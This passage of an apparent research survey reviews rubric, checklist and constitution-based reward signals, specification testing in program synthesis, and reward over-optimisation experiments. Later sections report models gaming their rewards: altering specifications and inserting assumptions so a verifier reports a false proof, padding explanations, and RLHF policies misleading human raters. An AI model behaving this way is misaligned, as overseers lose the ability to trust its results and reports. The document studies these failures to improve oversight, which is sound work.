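The policy then trained on the 40 per cent of pairs with the clearest differences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no reward model during training. It adjusts the policy directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

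For the main baselines, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the same requests, policy and training algorithm but changed how they chose the winning answer. Two baselines used Skywork and ArmoRM, which are reward models trained on preference labels. Another used the same 72B model as a plain judge, which again scored each answer 25 times but without a checklist.

| What chose the winner | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
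|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Plain judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure how well answers meet explicit requirements, with the strictest scoring for IFEval. The last two are win rates on general requests, and the AlpacaEval figure corrects for answer length.

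These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Checklists did best on explicit requirements, although on IFEval they only avoided the losses that the other methods caused. Skywork did better on general requests, scoring 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. Training on lists of requirements also suits tests that count how many requirements an answer meets.

The plain judge is the most informative baseline because it uses the same model as the checklist method, the same number of scores and nearly the same prompt. Even without the checking programs, the checklist policy scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points more than the plain judge's policy. A request to translate a greeting into Spanish suggests why. One answer was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The plain judge and the checking program both gave it 100, the same as the correct translation, while the judge with the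 checklist gave it 0.

The reward models were better at predicting preference labels. On RewardBench, which measures agreement with such labels, Skywork scored 89.9 on difficult chat pairs and 93.0 on safety, while the checklists scored 80.7 and 71.4. A reward signal can therefore match preference labels well and still train a policy that fails to follow parts of its instructions.

Checklists had other weaknesses. When training began from a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, adding the checking programs lowered the FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 55.8. Grading also took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. The checklists required no new labels, but the 72B judge had itself been trained on preference data.

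### Scoring a weighted rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubric scores as the reward itself instead of using them to choose between pairs. Let c be 1 if an answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and let w be that criterion's weight. For a rubric with k criteria,

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. With a single criterion and an exact checker, the formula reduces to RLVR.

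One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose answer A does the calculation and recommends all 780 at once, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

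| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

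The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A earns 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51, and answer B earns 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68. B correctly ranks higher, but A, the dangerous answer, still gets about half of the available reward. If the policy's other answers to this question average less than 0.51, training will make answer A more likely. The full wording of the fourth criterion also mentions the adjusted dose, so a strict judge might withhold that criterion's points and give A only 0.38. A program could set the reward to zero whenever the dose is unsafe, which a weighted average of these criteria cannot do.

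Gunjal and colleagues compared this formula with a looser method, in which the judge reads all the criteria and their importance labels and then gives one score from 1 to 10. The looser method did better overall and produced the paper's main result, a relative improvement of up to 31 per cent over a judge with no rubric. The test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

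These experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each baseline policy also trained on a language model's scores rather than on preference labels, so the study compares rubrics with automated ratings.

### How much the rubric adds

GPT-4o and a similar model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so a rubric gave the judge information that a judge without one lacked. A smaller experiment separates the effect of that information from the effect of using a rubric. The policy scored 23.9 per cent on HealthBench when the reward was a single overall score. It scored 31.7 per cent when the judge could see a reference answer, 32.0 per cent with a rubric written without the reference, and 35.9 per cent with a rubric based on it. Access to the reference answer alone therefore produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained. Rubrics written by physicians produced a score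 of 34.8 per cent, about the same as the best machine-written ones.

In this smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Physicians wrote the rubrics for both sets, so the policy was tested with the same kind of grading it was trained on. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly.

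GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check than HealthBench because it marks answers against a correct option instead of a list of criteria. Training with rubrics outperformed training on a judge's overall score by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a much smaller advantage than on HealthBench.

### Adding written rules to preference labels

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) derived their rules from existing preference labels. They took 256 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with machine-generated labels, and asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain why the preferred answers were better. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates. One rule is that answers should balance thoroughness and brevity. During training, a smaller model checked each answer against every rule, and the share of rules the answer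 satisfied determined an extra reward.

Wang and Xiong added this reward to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset, so the experiment compares rules plus labels with labels alone. A Llama-3-8B policy trained on both won 21.6 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The best policy trained without the rules won 16.8 per cent.

The judge's prompt also included a hand-written requirement that an answer be concise to satisfy any rule. Wang and Xiong tested two reduced versions of the method, in which they removed this requirement, the scaling of the rule reward, or both. The resulting policies had win rates of 14.5 and 16.5 per cent, slightly below the best baseline. The extracted rules alone therefore do not explain the gain, and the conciseness requirement may account for much of it.

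### Giving a reward model a principle

An ordinary reward model applies the same learned preferences to every task. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that also reads a principle, for example that good answers use concise language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles, 150 for training and 50 for testing. On the test principles, the model ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9 per cent of the time. When they removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent.

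The drop is large, but the test's design makes a drop almost unavoidable. Suppose one answer is short and another is long and full of examples. The short answer should win under a principle that favours brevity, and the long one under a principle that favours detail. A model that isn't given the principle ranks them the same way both times, so it is wrong once. The ablation shows that the model uses the principle, but not that principles are a better training signal than labels, especially since the training data included the equivalent of 173,000 preference pairs labelled by other language models.

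RM-Bench is a more useful test of the reward model because its correct answers do not change with the principle. In its hardest pairs, the wrong answer looks more detailed and polished than the right one. With a principle that put accuracy before presentation and length, the new reward model was right 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent for a Skywork model. But Qwen3-8B, the language model that Yu and colleagues built theirs on, already scored 74.4 per cent. The principle also named the bias that the test measures, so an overseer who did not know about that bias could not have written it.

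### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A rubric can make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two judges on 5,000 preference labels each, then gave them rubrics written by the language models they were trained from. Across four tests, these rubrics lowered the average accuracy of the judge based on Tulu 3 from 55.0 to 52.8 per cent and raised that of the judge based on Qwen3 slightly, from 74.7 to 75.6 per cent. Rubrics from a larger model raised the averages to 70.4 per cent for the Tulu 3 judge and 78.4 per cent for the Qwen3 judge.

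Kawabata and Sugawara then selected 300 difficult pairs for which the models had written both good and poor rubrics, according to GPT-5. The judges followed both kinds:

| Judge | No rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this gap comes from the grading itself. Still, a poor rubric led the judges to reject answers they would otherwise have correctly chosen.

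The C2 method uses preference labels to identify which rubrics help. For each labelled pair, a model writes 16 rubrics. If the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 without a rubric, a rubric that raises this to 0.7 counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.2 counts as misleading. A rubric that raises it only to 0.45 counts as neither, because the judge would still choose the wrong answer. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and ignore them.

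C2 raised the judges' average accuracy to 58.3 and 78.5 per cent. A Tulu 3 policy trained on the improved judge's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 25.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0 per cent when trained on the choices of the judge that used no rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train a rubric writer and a judge together, rewarding each when the judge's choice matches a preference label. Both methods use preference labels to assess the quality of rubrics.

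### Compressing preference labels into a constitution

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns a set of preference labels into a list of readable principles. It treats this as a compression problem, where the aim is to find at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. A language model first proposes principles that could explain each label. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these on the data and selects those that perform best.

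Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a dataset of human judgements to test whether a constitution could overcome a model's own preferences. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed labels, it agreed with 66 per cent of the labels on new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions that GPT-4o had written, so the result depended on the model applying the constitution as well as on the text.

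Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined this dependence more closely in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Suppose a constitution favours complete information, precise measurements and bullet points. Answer A is more complete, while answer B has the measurements and the bullet points. A majority vote of the three principles selects B. An executor that applies the most reliable principle first might select A. A language model that reads the whole constitution could select either, because the text does not specify how to combine the principles.

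Clifford and colleagues compared such executors on three datasets, using six language models. Given the same principles, a language model's choices matched a majority vote 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, their judgements of which answer it favoured matched in 72 per cent of cases. When a single model repeated the task, its judgements matched in 81 per cent of cases.

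Rewriting the principles using counterexamples raised the language model's agreement with the majority vote to 78 per cent. Agreement between models rose only slightly, to 73 per cent. Better wording therefore reduced ambiguity about how to combine the principles more than it reduced differences in how models interpret them.

The same labels can also produce very different constitutions. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often involve social and ethical questions, a constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7 per cent of new labels and one from GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0 per cent. The first emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the second emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. As with reward functions that are only partially identifiable, an overseer cannot tell from the data which constitution better describes what the raters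 wanted, and each fails to reproduce about a third of the labels.

### Twenty preference pairs against a thousand

A specification derived from labels can also guide a model without further training. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) converts 20 preference pairs into rules in ordinary language and applies them when the model answers. A language-model judge preferred these answers to those of a model trained by DPO on 1,000 pairs from the same data. It did so on all seven datasets, in 75 per cent of cases on average. The advantage was greatest on focused subjects, such as questions from Stack Exchange (83 per cent) and code (82 per cent). A fixed set of rules works less well on HH-Helpful, where requests can be about anything.

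Most of the content of the rules must come from the language model's prior knowledge and from the answers themselves rather than from the 20 choices, as with the reward code in ICPL. DPO on 1,000 pairs makes less use of that knowledge.

A thousand pairs is also a small training set for DPO. Viswanathan and colleagues trained on roughly 50,000, and the DPO runs in *Towards Spec Learning* updated only a small set of added weights. The results are good evidence for written rules when labels are scarce, but they don't show which method would do better with a large dataset. Most of the scores come from 100 instructions per dataset, and on one dataset only about 30 per cent of the judge's verdicts were usable.

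### Detailed rules or general principles

Developers' published specifications have moved towards general principles. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models have to use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The Model Spec still sets firm limits. Anthropic's 2026 constitution also relies mainly on values and explanations of them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions.

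The training experiments provide more support for detailed criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than a separate rubric for each prompt, because it missed what particular questions required. In one baseline from the checklist experiments, the 72B judge rated every answer on the same four general qualities. The policy trained on those ratings scored 80.0 on InFoBench, compared with 84.1 for the policy trained on checklists.

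Rubrics also helped small judges more than large ones, which matters to a developer who has to grade millions of answers cheaply. Specific criteria are also easier to audit, because an overseer can predict how a judge will apply "Is the generated text in Spanish?" much more reliably than how it will apply "be caring".

Detailed rules cover only the cases their author anticipated. In early checklist runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a general requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. Rules can also do harm in situations they weren't written for. A rule favoring bullet points may improve a set of instructions but spoil a letter of condolence, and a model that has learned the reason for the rule is more likely to apply it only where it helps.

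Precise weights seem to matter less than the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues found that a judge's overall score beat the weighted formula, and that removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 per cent. These results favour a detailed list that a judge applies with some discretion.

How much discretion is safe depends on the executor. Clifford and colleagues found that, with the original, unrefined principles, language models reproduced 64.5 per cent of new labels, while majority votes reproduced 60.7 per cent. They attribute such gaps to the model's ability to fill in missing criteria and settle conflicts using its own preferences. This helps if the overseer shares those preferences. If not, the overseer has delegated part of the decision to the model without writing down, or perhaps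 even noticing, which part.

OpenAI's argument is about models far more capable than the policies in these experiments, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. More capable models may need fewer rules, but none of the studies compared a frontier model trained on a detailed specification with one trained on a general specification. A developer can also combine general and detailed specifications by having a language model use a general constitution to write a detailed rubric for each prompt. People would then need to check a sample of those rubrics, because the C2 experiments found that a judge may follow a poor rubric even when its first judgement was right.

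## Program-synthesis studies: whether a written specification says what was meant

Checking whether a rubric captures a request is a fairly new problem for people who train language models, but it has long been familiar in program synthesis, the field that generates programs from a statement of what they should do. Users supply either a logical specification or example inputs and outputs, and a search procedure looks for a program that fits.

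Language models let users start from ordinary English instead. A machine cannot check a program against English, so researchers also ask language models to translate the request into a form it can check. *Intent Formalization* describes the central difficulty as the fact that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Programmers can test code against a specification, but they have no similar way to test the specification itself.

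### Two error rates for one condition

Researchers get around this difficulty by using problems for which someone has already recorded the right outputs. They run a candidate condition on those outputs and count each rejection as a false negative. They then alter the outputs to make them wrong and count each acceptance as a false positive.

Take the HumanEval version of duplicate removal, which drops every number that occurs more than once. GPT-4's short condition for it was that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input. A longer version, from *Intent Formalization*, adds that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the output. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], both accept the right output, [1, 3, 4]. They differ on altered outputs:

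| Altered output | What is wrong | Short condition | Longer condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Keeps a copy of 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | Everything is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 3] | 4 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 3, 4, 4] | 4 appears twice | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4, 3, 1] | The order is reversed | Accepts | Accepts |

The short condition has a false positive rate of 80 per cent on these outputs, and the longer one 40 per cent. The rates depend on which wrong outputs the tester thought of. Without the reversed list, the longer condition would have had a rate of 25 per cent.

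Now suppose the user wanted to keep one copy of each number. The right outputs for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], [3, 1, 3] and [ ] would be [1, 2, 3, 4], [3, 1] and [ ]. Both conditions reject two of these three, a false negative rate of 67 per cent, and both accept [1, 3, 4], which is now wrong. They fail because the same conditions now formalise the wrong reading of the request.

Many papers use "soundness" and "completeness" for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, but they differ on which term means which. In *Intent Formalization*, a sound specification accepts right outputs, while in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it rejects wrong ones. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" avoid the confusion.

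### Conditions written from prose

Endres and colleagues measured both rates on 164 Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. With the best prompt, 77 per cent of GPT-4's conditions accepted every correct output, and for 96 per cent of the problems, at least one of ten attempts produced such a condition. To check for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 write faulty programs, usually dozens per problem, and counted how many each condition caught.

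GPT-4's conditions were less likely to reject correct outputs when the prompt asked for only one aspect of the task, but they also caught fewer faulty programs. When the prompt asked for the whole task, 63 per cent of the conditions accepted every correct output, and those conditions caught 85 per cent of the faulty programs on average. When it asked for one aspect, 77 per cent accepted every correct output, and those caught 52 per cent of the faulty programs on average. One problem, for example, is to replace spaces in a text with underscores, and any run of more than two spaces with a dash. GPT-4's condition for the full rule was wrong. Its simpler condition, that the output contains no spaces, was right, but a program that deletes the whole text also satisfies it.

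The most common check tested only the output's type, such as whether it was a whole number. Conditions with such a check caught 27 per cent of faulty programs on average, while those that required part of the output to equal a calculated value caught 89 per cent. A set of conditions can therefore look thorough and have few false negatives but constrain the output very little.

Endres and colleagues also tried the method on 525 past bugs in real Java projects. A condition counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and held in all the tests on the repaired one. The conditions caught 64 bugs, or 12 per cent. In one case, padding made some lines in text-wrapping code longer than the set width, and GPT-4 turned a comment about the width limit into a check on line length. The method is less useful where nobody has written the requirement down.

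These models are several generations old, but newer ones also write specifications that miss faulty programs. Dai and colleagues cite a test of GPT-5 on the same Python problems. Of the specifications GPT-5 wrote that raised no false alarms on the reference program, only 39.5 per cent rejected every faulty program.

Testing a specification against deliberate errors can make it look stricter than it is. Endres and colleagues found that conditions caught fewer of the mistakes GPT-3.5 made while trying to solve a problem than of the mistakes it made on request. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) creates faulty programs by first making mechanical changes, such as swapping plus and minus signs, and uses a language model to add subtler errors when necessary.

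### A proof against the wrong specification

Verification languages such as Dafny include a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the user meant.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a Java method that should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it that a verifier accepted. For lower-case input, the specification requires only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. For all other permitted input, it allows any result. It also prohibits inputs such as "+", although the method handles them correctly. A repair has to tighten the specification's condition on outputs and loosen its condition on inputs.

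Measuring such errors in Dafny takes an extra step, because many specifications cover all numbers or all positions, which a computer cannot check by running them directly. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, replaced the body of each program with a fixed output and had the verifier check whether the specification held for that output. The specifications, most of them written by GPT-4, came from a collection in which experts had already labelled each one wrong, weak or strong.

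One specification labelled "strong" describes how to find the elements that two arrays share. It requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repeats. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5], but the specification also accepts [4] and [5], and it would accept an empty list. It rejected only 60 per cent of the altered outputs. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the specification by requiring the result to include every shared element. The experts had missed the same kind of gap as the programmer who typed "no element appears twice".

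Lahiri found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. In a few other cases, the specification was right and the tests were wrong; in one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25. The experts had correctly marked GPT-4's specification for the duplicate-removal request as wrong, since it kept one copy of each repeated number and the user wanted to drop them all. Most of the labels agreed with the automated scores, but the tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications, partly because the verifier had trouble with some kinds of statement.

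A language model is not a safe substitute for such tests. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a study of specifications for Rust programs, a model reviewing its own work approved 49 of 191 specifications that a concrete test had shown to be wrong. Some of those tests came from programming contests, where competitors wrote inputs to break each other's solutions.

*SpecRL* (2026) uses the false positive test as a training signal. It trains a model to write Dafny specifications and rewards it according to the share of wrong outputs the specifications reject. This reward needs a separate check that correct outputs pass, because a specification containing only the condition "false" would reject every output, including the correct ones.

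### Comparing independent versions

An overseer with a new request has no recorded outputs to test a specification against. One alternative is to have a language model write many specifications and choose the most common meaning, but the model may repeat the same mistake. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications, eight wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only five were correct, so a vote chose the wrong meaning.

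The method makes the model express the request in two different languages. It cuts ten initial specifications into fragments and builds two small languages from the fragments, designed so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten new specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

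Among accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs, those produced by this method rejected 98.6 per cent of faulty programs on the HumanEval problems and 96.2 per cent on a harder set of competition problems. The best alternative reached 92.8 and 78.3 per cent. But the share of accepted specifications that passed both tests, allowing the right outputs and rejecting faulty programs, ranged from 44 to 81 per cent, depending on the model, the problems and how strictly the researchers treated checks that timed out.

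The method also accepted a specification for only 30 per cent of the HumanEval tasks and 9 per cent of the competition tasks. These low rates are partly justified, since the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39 and 13 per cent of the tasks, respectively. Voting accepted a specification for 73 per cent of the HumanEval tasks, so many of those specifications must have been wrong.

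Using two languages instead of one reduced shared mistakes only modestly. Two wrong specifications of a HumanEval task had the same meaning 25 per cent of the time when they were in the same language and 22 per cent when they were in different languages. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies a similar test to two agents that separately formalise the same text in Dafny. In both tests, two specifications can match and still not mean what the user intended.

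Disagreement between specifications can be more informative. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but its description doesn't specify the answer when the word being searched for is empty. In one of the two languages, eight of the ten specifications required "false" for this case, while in the other all ten required "true". Dai and colleagues could not tell from this which answer was right, but it gave them a precise question to ask the user.

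### Asking about one example at a time

TiCoder, a tool introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), uses tests to clarify what a user meant by a request. A language model writes several programs and tests for the request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

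Suppose five programs keep one copy of each number and three drop all repeated numbers. The test "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4]" passes on three programs and fails on five, so its score is 3/5, or 0.6. A test on [1, 2] passes on all eight and scores 0, because the user's answer would eliminate no programs. The user's answer to the first test settles which reading they meant.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers from industry and PhD programmes. Each did three short tasks, one with each version of the tool, and had to find the correct program among up to five suggestions. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time without test questions and 84 per cent of the time when they confirmed or rejected two tests first. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64 per cent of the time,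 which was not significantly better than without test questions. Answering the questions did not significantly lengthen the tasks, and participants reported less mental effort.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone asked whether [1, 2, 4, 6] gives 0 correctly said yes, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Recognising a right output therefore seems easier than producing one, although nobody in that task had to reject a plausible wrong answer. When a user makes a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

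Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67 per cent of the time with no questions to the user, 82 per cent after one question and 84 per cent after five. A real user would gain less, because some of their answers would be wrong.

TiCoder's user judges examples, as a rater does, but each answer applies to an exact input and output and becomes a test that a machine can rerun. These judgements select among things a language model has written, as judgements of robot videos do in ICPL.

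### Rewarding a model with a program verifier

Once a specification is right, a verifier is a more demanding source of reward than a test suite, because it covers every input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards from a verifier in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. The model receives a fixed specification and writes a program along with the notes the verifier needs to complete a proof, such as facts that stay true throughout a loop. It can run the verifier, read the errors and revise its work for up to 20 turns.

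As with RLVR in general, a model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward when every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for each claim the verifier proves. Suppose a task has two categories of claims: two conditions on the output, with a category weight of 1, and four claims that the program never reads outside an array, with a category weight of 0.5. If the verifier proves one of the output conditions and all four array claims, the program scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. The model cannot raise its score by adding easy claims, because the list is fixed before it starts.

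A model can also get a proof by cheating. It can weaken the specification until its program meets it, or insert a statement that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove. In both cases the verifier works correctly and reports success. Ma and colleagues therefore added an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for forbidden assumptions. Its result overrides the verifier's:

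| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Before training on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the models failed the audit on 10 to 45 per cent of their submissions, depending on the model. They often rewrote specifications they had been told to leave alone. During training, the largest model's failure rate fell to nearly zero. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. After the audit penalised it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The search for assumptions uses a list of known constructs, so it can miss any not on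 the list.

On 124 DafnyBench tasks kept out of training, the largest model's success rate at writing verified programs rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. An otherwise identical run with the all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0 per cent, so most of the gain depended on partial credit. A second model that helped complete proofs accounted for 4.8 points. Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same tasks, which probably inflates all the trained models' scores slightly.

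In another experiment, a model had to repair a real software project and also prove a small program that represented the required behaviour. After training, it completed the proof for 88.1 per cent of the problems, but its repair passed the project's hidden tests for only 72.5 per cent, up from 59.6. The verifier checked only the small program, so a valid proof could accompany a faulty repair.

### From short functions to honesty and helpfulness

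Most of these results concern short, self-contained functions. The median specification in DafnyBench is 16 lines long, with two conditions on the output. *Intent Formalization* lists software with side effects and changing internal state as an open problem, and goals such as honesty and helpfulness are even harder to specify. The error rates for short functions are therefore probably a best case for written specifications in general.

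The method of testing a specification in both directions should carry over to rubrics and constitutions. An overseer could collect answers they consider honest, alter each one by inventing a source or removing an important caveat, and count how many of the altered answers a rubric still accepts. Good answers alone would not expose a rubric that accepts nearly everything. TiCoder's way of choosing questions could help too. If two readings of "be helpful" favour different answers to the same request, the overseer's choice between those answers is more informative than a label on a pair where the readings agree. None of these studies tried either idea on a rubric or a constitution.

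Proof is much less likely to carry over, because no solver can establish that two descriptions of helpfulness are equivalent, and the right answer depends on who is asking and why. Honesty poses a further problem. A system that wrongly says "The meeting is on Tuesday" has made an honest mistake if it read the wrong date, but has lied if it read the right one. A condition on inputs and outputs can't distinguish these cases, so a checker for honesty would also need evidence of what the system knew.

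## Exploitation experiments: what policies do with a flawed signal

The program-synthesis studies mostly measured error rates on fixed collections of outputs, but a policy in training changes its outputs to raise the reward. To observe it exploiting a flaw, researchers need to score the same behaviour with both the flawed signal that trains the policy and a better one that is not used in training.

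### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then trained a policy against each proxy. During policy training, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

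They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any training. Its curve is

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

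The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to 0 when d is 4. Whatever the constants, best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

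Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger policy exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy was the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise. With such noise, picking answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rose. The proxies' errors must therefore have been either systematic or much more extreme than bell-shaped noise. The experiment can't show what people would have thought of the answers, because the gold judge was a reward model too.

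*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements were the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Answers that persuade raters

Human ratings can also be a flawed signal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had people judge outputs from a model before and after RLHF, using reading questions and programming problems for which a computer could determine the right answer. After RLHF, their approval rose out of proportion to any gain in correctness, and they accepted more of the wrong answers.

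The comparison of wrong answers used only problems that both versions of the model had failed. Suppose raters accept 40 of the original model's answers to 100 such problems and 60 of the trained model's. All of these answers are wrong, so the extra 20 acceptances must come from how the trained model presents its answers. A rater who can check only part of an answer can miss errors in the rest, just as a test suite with few tests can.

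### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward of every output. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it.

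The true reward is mainly the F1 score of the cited features. Late in one training run, the model cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Its precision (the share of cited features that mattered) was 3/8 and its recall (the share of necessary features it cited) was 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.55.

A common substitute for this calculation checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision. Any list that includes the right three is sufficient, so the padded explanation gets a full score. After a 4-billion-parameter model trained against this checker for 150 steps, its checker score on new cases was 0.940, but its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. In two runs with the sufficiency checker, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and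 from 5.1 to 8.6.

Another checker looked only at the outcome, meaning whether the explanation contained the right word, "allow" or "block". The model nearly always got this word right, which left it with almost nothing to learn from. As in the first section's example, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

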